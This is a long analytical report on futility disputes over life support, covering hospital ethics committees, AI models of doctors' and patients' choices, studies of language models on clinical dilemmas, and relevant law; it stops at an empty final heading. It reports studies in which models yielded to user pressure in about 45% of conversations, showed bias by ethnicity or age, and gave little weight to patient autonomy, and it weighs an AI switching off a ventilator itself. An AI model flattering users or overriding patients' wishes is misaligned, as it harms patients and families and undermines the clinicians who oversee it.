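The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of procedure. The result of a lottery is fair, whatever it is, if everyone agreed to take part. A criminal trial aims at an answer that is correct independently of the trial, so even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. An ethics committee is partly like a trial, because there are facts about whether the patient would have wanted the ventilator and whether the patient feels pain, and a committee can follow every rule and still get them wrong. There may be no agreed answer to whether unconscious life is worth prolonging, but the family, unlike the people in a lottery, never agreed to let the committee choose one. They have good reason to accept its choice only if its members did not already share the hospital's view.

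Critics doubt that a hospital's own committee can meet that condition. Truog says committee members are unavoidably "insiders" who have absorbed the values of the clinical world, and he fears that the Texas procedure will become a rubber stamp. He cites Baylor, where the committee agreed with the clinical team in 43 of 47 cases. But the Baylor committee did not simply approve what doctors wanted. It rejected the doctor's view in four of the ten reviews it held, and most of the families in the 47 cases had agreed before any formal review. Still, we cannot tell from agreement rates whether a committee is independent, since doctors may bring only their clearest cases.

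Pope is concerned about who sits on these committees and who pays them. In a survey of about 200 Texas hospitals, 56% had a separate committee for judging whether treatment was appropriate. Half of those committees had five members or fewer, and hardly any included someone from the community. Members who work for a hospital may be reluctant to commit it to months of unpaid care. Pope notes that at one large Houston hospital, at least seven patients whose treatment was stopped had no insurance. Without knowing how many similar patients were uninsured, nobody can tell whether money affected those decisions.

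Defenders answer that committees replaced something worse. A Dr Pickell told the Texas Medical Association that before committees existed, "The doctor would just decide." Texas Alliance for Life said in a court brief that another anti-abortion group, the Texans for Life Coalition, dropped its opposition to the Act after seeing its benefits. Committee members who work in hospitals also understand the medicine. These are good reasons to prefer a committee to a single doctor, but they do not show that the committee should make the final decision.

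### Notice, reasons, outsiders and appeal

Kalilah Roberson-Reese's case, which Pope describes, shows how each safeguard can help. She was put on a ventilator at Memorial Hermann Hospital in Houston after amniotic fluid entered her lungs during a caesarean. Her breathing tube later fell out, and the lack of oxygen caused serious brain damage. Within days the hospital began the Texas procedure. She had used up her Medicaid benefits and, according to a 2006 court petition, the hospital had a financial incentive to give her bed to an insured patient. The hospital may also have been responsible for a mistake in her care.

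According to the petition, her mother learned on a Friday that the committee would meet on Monday. Longer notice would have let her obtain the medical records and find an outside doctor to check the prognosis, and a right to attend the meeting is of little use without time to do so.

The committee recorded its decision on a printed one-page form with no space for an explanation. Writing out reasons forces members to check whether the evidence supports them, and lets the family dispute them. If Klein's committee had written down its chair's five questions, anyone could have seen that they measured disability rather than the effect of treatment. Written reasons can still conceal a motive, so they work best when someone outside the hospital will read them.

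Committee members from outside the hospital have no employer to protect and may bring values that the staff lack. Reformers have proposed reserving a quarter of the seats for them, including members of disability organisations, or using a wholly external committee. But a few outsiders can be outvoted and may defer to the doctors. Tinslee Lewis's committee included a few and still voted unanimously. The Harvard teaching hospitals support a community ethics committee with no financial or social ties to them, but when Truog described it in 2009, it advised on policy and not on individual patients.

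An appeal adds a decision-maker the hospital did not choose. Pope suggests borrowing the rules that apply when hospitals discipline their own doctors. Under those rules, a judge checks that the procedure was fair and that substantial evidence supports the decision, but does not decide the case afresh. Such a review might catch a hospital that was hiding an error, but it would do little for a family that accepts the prognosis and disagrees only about whether life is worth prolonging.

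Truog wants families to have fuller access to the courts. Boston Children's Hospital, whose policy he helped to write, tells parents that they can seek a court order and offers to pay for a lawyer if they cannot afford one. By 2009 the hospital had used the policy several times without ever stopping treatment over parents' objections. In some cases the doctors decided that refusing treatment would do more harm than good, and in others the parents were relieved that someone else had decided. Truog kept no precise records, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that letting families appeal need not lead to constant litigation.

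### When the patient feels no pain and another hospital is willing

Suppose an unconscious woman could live for years on a ventilator, and her family, like the parents of the unconscious girl, has found a hospital abroad that will treat her. The argument from suffering does not apply. Integrity gives her doctors little reason to stop, since they need only continue until she leaves, and the other hospital's offer shows that some other doctors find the treatment acceptable. If her family is paying, the argument from shared resources is also weak.

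The patient's own wishes still count. If she had said clearly that she never wanted to live like this, her family would wrong her by moving her to the second hospital, even though it is willing to take her and she would never know. But without such evidence, or if she shared her family's belief that life should always continue, very little is left to justify overriding them. A judge could still find that she gains nothing from being alive, as the English best interests test allows, but doctors and judges have no special authority on that kind of value judgement.

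If no other hospital will take the patient, her family's arguments are as strong as before, but her doctors and nurses face years of providing care they believe is wrong. Most disputes that reach a final decision are of this kind, because willing hospitals are hard to find.

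## What do AI systems already contribute to end-of-life decisions?

Researchers have built AI systems that supply some of the evidence in these disputes. Each system estimates what will happen to the patient, what doctors would decide, or what the patient would want.

None of these estimates shows that treatment ought to stop. Suppose an unconscious man is on a ventilator. One system gives a 95% chance that he will die within six months, another estimates that 80% of intensive care doctors would withdraw treatment, and a third gives a 70% chance that he would have refused it. The forecast of death doesn't settle whether to stop, because he might have valued the time he has left. The 80% figure describes what doctors would do, and most doctors could be wrong about whether his life is worth prolonging. The 70% figure comes closest to a reason for stopping, since doctors normally have to respect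 a refusal. But he never actually refused, and even a well-calibrated system would be wrong about three in ten such patients.

Most existing systems forecast outcomes, and recent ones are only moderately good at telling apart patients who will have different outcomes. Giving them more information doesn't always help. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tested language models on patients with eleven types of cancer. For every type, the models ranked patients' risk of death less accurately when the researchers included similar patients than without them, though the drop was clearly more than chance in only five.

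### A model of what intensive care doctors would decide

Dutch doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment they judge futile. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which facts about a patient lead doctors to that judgement. The team came from two Amsterdam hospitals, Delft University of Technology and Councyl, the Delft company that developed the technology. Four of the researchers own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

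The researchers did not ask doctors to explain their decisions, because people often make such decisions by intuition. Instead they ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options and researchers infer from the choices what mattered to them. Doctors from both hospitals first helped to draw up a list of twelve factors:

- the patient's age, frailty, and life expectancy before admission;
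- whether the patient is getting worse or merely not improving, how much the patient is suffering, and how much longer intensive care is likely to last;
- the expected impairment of the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion afterwards;
- whether the patient or family would find the expected disabilities acceptable.

The researchers invited 75 doctors, and 36 (26 specialists and 10 fellows) completed the experiment between December 2023 and April 2024. For each of 25 invented patients, each doctor chose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it, which produced 900 choices.

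A statistical model then assigned weights to the factors. For each patient, it adds up the weights to get a score C for continuing and a score T for the trial, while withdrawal always scores zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1)

Thoral and colleagues call the model's fit good, with a McFadden's rho-squared of 0.25. This statistic starts from the log-likelihood, which is higher (closer to zero) when a model makes the doctors' actual choices more probable. Guessing at random among three options gives −989 for the 900 choices, and the fitted model gives −716. The adjusted version of the statistic also subtracts a penalty of one for each of the model's 26 weights:

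1 − (−716 − 26)/(−989) = 0.25

This does not mean that the model is right a quarter of the time. It gives the doctors' actual choices an average probability of about 45% (the geometric mean), compared with 33% for random guessing. That is better than chance but leaves much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained. The model would probably do somewhat worse on new doctors, because the researchers measured its fit on the same choices they had used to build it.

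The published weights also make it possible to see how much each factor matters. Take a patient who is slightly frail, is not improving and has severe brain damage. The patient has mild heart problems and moderate lung problems, will need a feeding tube and months more intensive care, but is not suffering much. Before admission, the patient's life expectancy was more than five years. The model predicts these choices:

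| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, disabilities possibly acceptable | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| Aged 85, disabilities possibly acceptable | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| Aged 55, disabilities probably unacceptable | 16% | 36% | 49% |

A patient's being thirty years older moves the doctors towards withdrawal about as much as the patient's own rejection of the disabilities. This may be partly because "more than five years" covers both six years and thirty. The percentages are approximate because the model assumes that each step in age has the same effect, which the researchers found was not quite true.

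### What follows from encoding doctors' habits

A doctor using the system fills in the twelve factors on a web page and sees the predicted percentage of intensive care doctors who would make each choice. In the published example, 9% would continue. Each factor is green if it favours continuing and red if it favours stopping, with a stronger colour for a larger effect.

This could help a doctor who is about to make an unusual decision. If the doctor wants to withdraw treatment and the system predicts that 7% of colleagues would, that is a good reason to get a second opinion. It may also help families by showing them which factors count. The 85-year-old's daughter could ask why her mother's age matters so much, which is difficult when the doctor relies on intuition.

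But nothing in the system shows that its weights are justified. If doctors give age too much weight, the system will too, and its percentages may make the habit look like a professional standard. Thoral and colleagues warn that the system may reinforce majority opinions. They think showing a percentage, rather than advice, partly prevents this. That may not be enough, since a doctor who wants to continue treatment may lose confidence on seeing that only 9% of colleagues would agree. If doctors start following the system, they will also agree more in later surveys, which people could easily mistake for evidence that the system was right.

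The majority in this case is also a small group from two hospitals in one city. Fellows gave frailty more weight than specialists did. In similar experiments that Thoral and colleagues cite, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, so doctors' habits may sometimes keep patients on treatment longer than the public would want. The experiment also left out the patient's diagnosis, earlier talks with the family and any change in the patient's condition. Thoral and colleagues say the system should not replace clinical judgement, and recommend testing the model with the general public and patient groups.

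### Predicting what the patient would want

Surrogates often do not know what the patient would have chosen, a problem that preference predictors address. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates' guesses are rarely more than 68% accurate, even among close relatives. Researchers usually measure this accuracy by asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in a hypothetical illness, and asking their relatives to guess the answer.

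The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the original Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in different situations and look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age and sex. When a patient could no longer decide, the predictor would estimate their wishes from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would not draw on the patient's own values.

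A personalised version is meant to answer that objection. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, defend the idea against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Developers would further train an existing language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and interviews. The result would be a kind of "digital psychological twin" that could estimate how the patient would respond to a particular choice.

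Nobody has yet shown that such a twin can reliably predict decisions about life support. The best evidence so far comes from simpler machine-learning models. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added personal values and preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Partners were right about 58% of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study.

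On those figures, out of every hundred people, the best model would correctly predict the wishes of 13 more than their partners would, but would be wrong about 29. Some partners answered that they did not know, which would lower their score if the researchers counted those answers as mistakes. Part of the model's score may also come from guessing the more common answer, as with predictions of survival. Predicting a general wish about resuscitation is also easier to test than predicting whether someone would want to stay on a ventilator after three weeks with little improvement.

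The podcast also reports that age and sex were stronger predictors than medical history or personal values. This counts against the idea that personal information makes the prediction more respectful. It also suggests that such a model may be least accurate for people whose wishes are unusual for their age and sex, such as an old man who wants everything possible done because of his faith. If his family objects to withdrawing life support, they may be asking for what he would have wanted.

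A few examples in a prompt may not be enough to teach a language model what one person prefers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, but the examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% in one version of the test, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not pick up from a prompt. A personalised predictor might do better because its developers would train it on the patient's data.

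A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a personalised predictor of patients' preferences. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This is well above the usual accuracy of relatives, but the comparison is valid only if participants answered before seeing the system's answers.

### Objections to preference predictors, and replies

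*Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (Annoni, 2024) argues that giving patients the treatment they would have chosen is not the same as respecting their autonomy. If a friend correctly guesses how you would vote and fills in your ballot, you still have not voted. Annoni thinks tools that predict patients' choices may be worth developing for other reasons, such as honouring the patient's identity and making the decision easier for surrogates.

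The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a relative who guesses correctly. A relative has a better claim if the patient chose them as surrogate, because that choice was an exercise of autonomy. By the same reasoning, a patient could choose in advance to have a predictor consulted.

Another objection is that a language model cannot understand a person's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment in a coma without knowing his reasons. They add that a predictor could point to evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote, after his friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live unable to communicate. His family could read the email and judge how much it matters. Giving a family such evidence is much better than giving them a bare percentage, provided someone checks that the email exists. A language model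 can also produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary, and this example shows how that could happen. If the man's emails state his wishes clearly, his family needs a search tool rather than a prediction. If they contain only holiday plans and jokes, they may offer little basis for predicting his wishes about a ventilator. Earp and colleagues answer, in effect, that a model may find patterns in far more material than any relative could remember. Only testing can show whether such patterns exist and are strong enough to use.

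Critics also object to the data such a model would use. Private messages involve other people, and many users post on social media only what they want others to see. Earp and colleagues would ask people for permission before they lose capacity, and would run the model on a local computer so the data need not go to another company. They point out that people may also present a polished version of themselves when they talk to a doctor about future care, but a patient there at least knows that the subject is medical treatment.

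Consent does not fix missing or biased records. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. It also reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could treat a patient's distrust of hospitals as a settled wish for treatment, or miss a real wish because nobody wrote it down.

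People also change their minds. In an interview published by Harvard (2025), a clinician observes that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. A predictor trained on what a man wrote when he was healthy could therefore correctly predict that he would refuse treatment, even if he would later have regretted refusing. Advance directives have the same weakness, though the people who write them have at least considered whether they would want treatment.

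A predictor of patients' treatment preferences cannot help with a patient like Charlie Gard or Alfie Evans, who never had views about treatment. It may be most useful for adults with no relatives or friends to speak for them, because otherwise people who know nothing about the patient often make the decision.

### Whether hospitals use them

No hospital appears to use a preference predictor for real decisions. In October 2025, Belanger reported in the Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* that experts in the field knew of no hospital that had deployed one, though the AI researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was trying to get one deployed. In February 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The Singapore system is still a proof of concept.

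Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022), in *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, interviewed staff at a university hospital and found considerable openness to AI support, so staff reluctance may not be the main obstacle to its use. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the main barrier is design, because a predictor has to fit how doctors and families make urgent decisions, for example after a severe brain injury.

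Language models may help sooner with explaining decisions to families. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested this in one intensive care unit with invented scenarios and found that explanations doctors had revised from AI drafts received higher ratings. A clearer explanation may prevent some disputes, but it can also make a weak case for withdrawal sound more convincing.

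### How language models answer clinical dilemmas

General-purpose language models can also recommend what to do. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested this on 50 dilemmas from several fields, including critical and palliative care. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options and included the wishes of the patient or surrogate. In January 2026 the researchers gave each case to 12 models, ten times per model, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They told the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient and to choose one option. Twenty-five American doctors answered the same cases. The leading developers have since released newer models.

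Doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes, and a typical case split them about 18 to 7. On repeated runs of the same case, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided doctors most. They usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

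A model's consistency would remove one kind of unfairness, since a patient's treatment would no longer depend on which doctor was on duty. But someone who asks the model ten times and gets the same answer each time may think the matter is clear when a third of doctors would disagree. If many hospitals used one model, its values would also influence decisions in all of them.

Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each of 12 models gave to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight were within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6 and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. In a dispute over life support, such a model might be more likely than most doctors to override what the patient wanted. The percentages are uncertain because they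 depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When other doctors judged which values the options served, only two models kept the same ranking of all four values, though GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still among the furthest from the doctors.

In tests on three models, paraphrasing the cases changed fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question and 23% when they reversed the ethically important facts. This is reassuring about stability, but it does not show that the answers were right. The study compared models with individual doctors, not with an ethics committee that had discussed the case. It also ruled out delay and compromise, so a model could not suggest a one-week trial, a second opinion or a transfer.

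Models change their advice much more often when someone argues with them. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), simulated patients and caregivers pressed models for a worse option over several turns of conversation. By the fifth turn, the models had changed their advice in about 45% of conversations with either group, compared with about 15% when the user was neutral. The cases were not specifically about the end of life, but a surrogate who wants treatment to continue and a doctor who wants it to stop are both likely to press their case, so the model's recommendation could depend on which of them is using it.

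A model's advice could also depend on who the patient is. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two sets of questions designed to expose bias. A substantial proportion of the model's answers contained bias related to ethnicity, age or diagnosis, including answers about pain relief and access to care. Results from such questions do not show how often bias would appear in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently. A hospital could check its own model by changing only the patient's ethnicity or age and comparing the recommendations.

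## May an AI judge care futile and end it over a family's objections?

A man has been unconscious and on a ventilator for three weeks, since he had a stroke. An AI system gives him a 2% chance of ever regaining consciousness. His doctors want to stop the ventilator, and his daughter objects. *AI can recommend; humans must decide* (2026), a letter to the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes a similar patient and treats the remaining question as one of responsibility rather than accuracy.

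How far that is true depends on whether the hospital lets the system advise on the man's prognosis, represent his wishes, rule on the dispute, or stop the ventilator itself.

### One patient and four roles

Advising on prognosis is the least controversial role for AI. If a forecast of a 2% chance of waking is accurate, one in 50 such patients will wake. But on the simple model of benefit and burden, stopping treatment at 2% is right only if waking is worth less than 49 times the burden of failed treatment, and the forecast does not supply that ratio. Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, makes a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* She expects AI to help with prognosis, but says a chance of survival below 5% "alone is not enough to tell us what we ought to do". She would see that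 figure differently after a violent assault than in someone with a long illness who did not want to go through treatment again.

*Algorithmic care* (Batôt and Belli, 2025) describes a forecasting tool at the University of Pennsylvania that flagged cancer outpatients at high risk of dying within 180 days, so that doctors would ask about their wishes sooner. Only 45% of the flagged patients died in that time, and the system missed 73% of the deaths. A false alarm led only to a conversation that could have waited, but if it were used to stop a ventilator, it could kill someone who would have lived.

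In the second role, the system might read the man's old messages and estimate a 75% chance that he would have refused the ventilator, while his daughter insists he would want it. *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian intensive care society, on a similar proposal. For patients without an advance directive, AI would search recorded conversations with doctors, or build a "social portrait" from purchases and social media.

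The committee wants the proposal rejected in its current form. Patients who know that a recording exists may censor themselves. The software may also discount the one conversation in which a patient stated a clear wish, because that conversation differs from the others. And if the software's portrait of the patient contradicts the family's account, doctors have to choose between them when the family is least able to cope with the conflict.

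Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* questions Annoni's hope that such tools would make things easier for families. A family that sees no benefit in dialysis could be distressed to learn that an algorithm favours it because of Facebook posts from three years ago.

The daughter can still dispute a forecast or an estimate of her father's wishes, because someone else has yet to decide. In the third role, the system makes the final decision. To do so, it has to decide how much weight to give the 2%, the 75% and her objection.

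In the fourth role, software connected to the ventilator carries out the ruling. If a nurse has to turn the machine off instead, one more person can notice a mistake or refuse. Apart from that safeguard, the third and fourth roles may differ less than they seem to. Batôt and Belli apply the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds people equally responsible for what they do and what they let happen when they can foresee the result. On that view, a hospital that lets a machine act on its own ruling is as responsible for the death as one whose doctor turns off the ventilator.

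### What the law allows now

Legislators and judges had people in mind when they made the rules on ending life support, and no court appears to have applied those rules to an AI ruling. The likely position is this:

| Role of the AI | Texas | England |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on prognosis | Doctors and committee members may consider its forecast | Doctors and judges may consider its forecast |
| Speaks for the patient's wishes | The surrogate may consult it but still speaks for the patient | A judge may treat its estimate as evidence |
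| Rules on the dispute | Its ruling cannot replace the committee's | Its ruling cannot replace the judge's |
| Stops the ventilator | No immunity unless a doctor and a committee have acted first | Forbidden until a judge has ruled |

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) applies when an "attending physician" refuses a request for treatment, so the committee has nothing to review until a doctor refuses. The daughter is entitled to each committee member's name and title, which makes sense only if the members are people. The section doesn't prohibit them from consulting an AI system during their private deliberations. But a hospital that let software replace the doctor or the committee would probably lose the immunity it gets by following the procedure.

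The section would also limit the system's influence in two ways. The committee must consider whether treatment goes against the patient's "clearly documented desires". A 75% estimate would not count as documentation, though an old email might. Staff may not record life-sustaining treatment as medically unnecessary until the waiting period ends, so a hospital could not let software label the man's ventilator that way on the day of the forecast.

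In England, the Court of Appeal's decision in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust* (2026) requires an unresolved dispute with a family over withdrawing life support to go to the Court of Protection, at least until the UK Supreme Court decides the appeal it is due to hear in January 2027. Lord Justice Baker quoted a warning from the 1993 Anthony Bland case that a doctor who stops treatment without going to court is "judge in his own cause". A hospital that used its own AI system to settle the dispute would be in much the same position.

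Baker also quoted the Supreme Court's 2018 description of a proper second opinion in tube-feeding cases. The second doctor should come from outside the organisation where practical, examine the patient, study the records and reach an independent judgement. Running the software again would not meet that standard, and an outside doctor who relied on the same software might not either. English law protects someone who treats a patient lacking capacity and "reasonably believes" the treatment is in the patient's best interests. A doctor who accepted the 2% without checking it might struggle to show that a belief based on it was reasonable.

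Data protection law is a further obstacle. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* restricts significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". Since 5 February 2026, nobody may take such a decision using health data unless the patient has explicitly consented, or the decision both serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law or contract. The unconscious man cannot consent, though he might have done so in advance. Even where the Act allows an automated decision, he must be able to contest it and have a person intervene, which in practice someone else would have to do for him.

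Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a similar restriction. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By analogy, the 2% forecast might count as the decision if doctors nearly always followed it, although no court seems to have extended the ruling to intensive care. The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal is not yet law. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments had only just agreed their negotiating position.

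The EU AI Act's *Article 14* also requires that AI systems classified as high-risk be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and halt them "in a safe state". For a system that controlled a ventilator, that would presumably mean the ventilator kept running. These duties are not yet in force. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Cobalt. In France, where a doctor decides and a judge can suspend the decision, the earlier date would apply to a judge's software and the later one to a doctor's, if the doctor's software counts as a medical device.

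Under *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act, AI may support a judge, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital does not create a separate prohibition, but it explains the law and shows what legislators intended. The European Commission also treats software that drafts suggestions for a court's final decision as high-risk.

Several American states have restricted insurers' use of AI. Under a California law in force since 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny cover for care as not medically necessary. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make such a denial, even in part. These laws would help the daughter if an insurer refused to pay for her father's ventilator, but they do not apply to a hospital that wants to switch it off. Another 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for recommendations on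 diagnosis or treatment, but they must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. That law would let her father's doctor use the forecast, but it gives the software no authority of its own.

### The case for letting an AI rule

The argument for letting an AI decide begins with the faults of human decision-makers, one of which is inconsistency. The neurologist Ayham Alkhachroum, interviewed in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025), observes that hospitals differ widely in how often they withdraw life support after severe brain injury. If every hospital used the same AI system, a patient's survival would depend less on which hospital treated them.

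But a system can respond only to differences it knows about. Suppose two men have the same scans and the same 2% chance. One told his daughter that he wanted every possible day, and the other told his daughter that he dreaded being kept alive by machines. If neither conversation is on record and no one listens to the daughters, the system will give both men the same ruling and fail one of them.

Software also does not get tired, whereas a committee may give less attention to the last file it reads on a long day. This is an advantage in checking records, but it does not guarantee steady judgement, since language models often change their advice when someone keeps arguing with them. A committee using such a model would at least have to ensure that neither the daughter nor the doctors could argue with it in private.

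A third advantage is that the system has no personal stake in the decision, since it has no salary to protect, no colleagues to please and no work to dread, though its owner may have one. An opinion piece from Fox News points out that an algorithm tilted towards withdrawal could save money for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, while one tilted towards treatment could bring a hospital revenue. It also warns that hackers have broken into several hospital systems. A committee member who favours the hospital's finances has to argue for that view in front of the others, but a small change to a model's weights could bias the decision without anyone in the room noticing.

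An AI could have ruled within minutes in the case of Robert Barnor, who died on the morning of his hearing. But much of the time in these disputes is spent getting records and second opinions, looking for another hospital, and seeing whether the patient improves, and a faster ruling would not shorten any of that. Alkhachroum also warns that early withdrawal can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A system trained on the resulting deaths would become too pessimistic, and ruling quickly would make the problem worse.

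In Barnor's case, a quick ruling would have been most useful if it had kept dialysis going until a judge could hear the evidence. A hospital could give an AI the power to delay a withdrawal but not to order one. A mistaken delay would mean a few more days of treatment, which would matter if the patient was in pain, but the hospital could correct it, unlike a mistaken withdrawal. None of the laws on these disputes provides for this.

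Finally, an AI could review every case, including those where the family agrees to withdrawal. In those cases, usually nobody outside the treating team checks whether the prognosis was sound. The AI could flag a patient whose doctors tested for awareness before a sedative had worn off. This may be its most valuable use, because it could catch mistakes that families never think to question. It would need no authority to do this, since it would only have to alert someone who can stop the withdrawal.

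### Which objections better systems would remove

Another objection is that an AI judge's reasoning is opaque, though engineers may be able to make it less so. The daughter needs reasons she can challenge, but the explanation a language model writes may not describe the process that produced its ruling. Furlan and colleagues worry that doctors will have to answer for recommendations they cannot explain, but note that simpler models, such as regression or explicit rules, are easier to interpret.

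People also give reasons that were not their real ones, so it would be unfair to demand perfectly accurate explanations only from software. In one way, software is easier to test than a committee, because a hospital can rerun a patient's case with one detail changed, whereas a committee can't forget the case and decide it again. If changing only the patient's insurer produces a different ruling, the hospital has found a factor that the written explanation left out.

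A second technical problem is that one flaw can affect many hospitals at once. Batôt and Belli warn of a "monoculture" of decision-making. They cite an American algorithm that used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

Suppose that 100 hospitals each decide ten disputes a year, and that any decision-maker, human or machine, has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes half its rulings wrong. With a separate committee at each hospital, about five hospitals will have the flaw, and about 25 of the 1,000 rulings will be wrong. If all the hospitals share one AI system, the average is still 25, but there is a 95% chance that the flaw causes no errors and a 5% chance that it causes 500.

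A shared system has a disadvantage that its average error rate doesn't show. A family at a hospital with a flawed committee can seek a second opinion elsewhere, but if every hospital uses the same flawed system, the second opinion will be wrong too. However, engineers can correct a shared flaw everywhere at once if someone finds it. Using several systems built independently would reduce the danger, though systems trained on similar records could still make similar mistakes.

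Better engineering would do little to settle who is responsible for a mistake. If the man would have woken, his daughter will want to know who was wrong. Batôt and Belli argue that responsibility spreads among the people who supplied the data, designed the model and wrote the hospital's protocol, until nobody is fully responsible for the result. They want someone to be clearly responsible for every foreseeable outcome. Furlan and colleagues also want clear accountability, even when a hospital describes its AI as mere "decision support".

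The contrast with human decision-makers is less sharp than this suggests. A Texas doctor who follows the procedure is immune even if the prognosis was wrong, so the law already leaves families with no one to sue for some fatal errors. Legislators could make a hospital liable for every mistaken AI ruling, which would give the daughter more than she has now. But she might want more than compensation. She can ask a doctor to explain the decision in person, and the doctor can regret it and may decide differently next time because of her father. Batôt and Belli deny that current AI systems can be moral agents in this sense.

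The law also needs to address the owner's profit, because even a more accurate system would serve the interests of whoever set its goals. A public body could own the system, publish its weights and forbid payments that depended on its rulings. Without such rules, the daughter would have good reason to distrust even a perfect forecast, because she could not tell whether the hospital's interests had influenced it.

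The objection about values is the hardest to overcome. Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see how many patients wake, but no later event can show that a ruling gave the right weight to a small chance of waking, or to life without awareness. A better model might predict more accurately what most people would decide, but that would not make the majority's view binding on a family that disagrees.

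Doctors have no special authority over whether a life is worth prolonging, even though they are intelligent and well informed. If that is right, a future AI would not gain such authority just by being more intelligent, though it might weigh the arguments about values more carefully than any committee. Its authority would have to come from somewhere else, such as a law or the patient's own choice. If the man had written, while he was able to, that he wanted a particular system to decide for him, his daughter would be objecting to his choice as well as to the machine's ruling, and the case for the AI would be much stronger.

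### Whose conscience is at stake?

Professional integrity is one of the main arguments for letting doctors refuse to provide treatment, and it may not apply to an AI system. The argument is that people should not have to act against their convictions. Nobody has shown that an AI system has such convictions, so it could not refuse to ventilate the man on grounds of conscience. It could only report that his doctors or nurses objected.

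More automation might weaken the argument for withdrawal. If machines did most of the suctioning, turning and monitoring, fewer nurses would have to give care they thought was wrong. The man's suffering and other patients' need for the bed would still count, but staff distress would count for less.

The argument can also justify refusing to carry out the machine's decision. Suppose the system rules that the ventilator should stop, but the nurse who has to turn it off believes the man squeezed her hand that morning. If a doctor may refuse to continue treatment on grounds of integrity, a nurse should be able to refuse to end it on the same grounds. A hospital that connected the system directly to the ventilator would avoid this refusal, but it would also lose the nurse's observation.

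### A rule that an AI must never end life support over an objection

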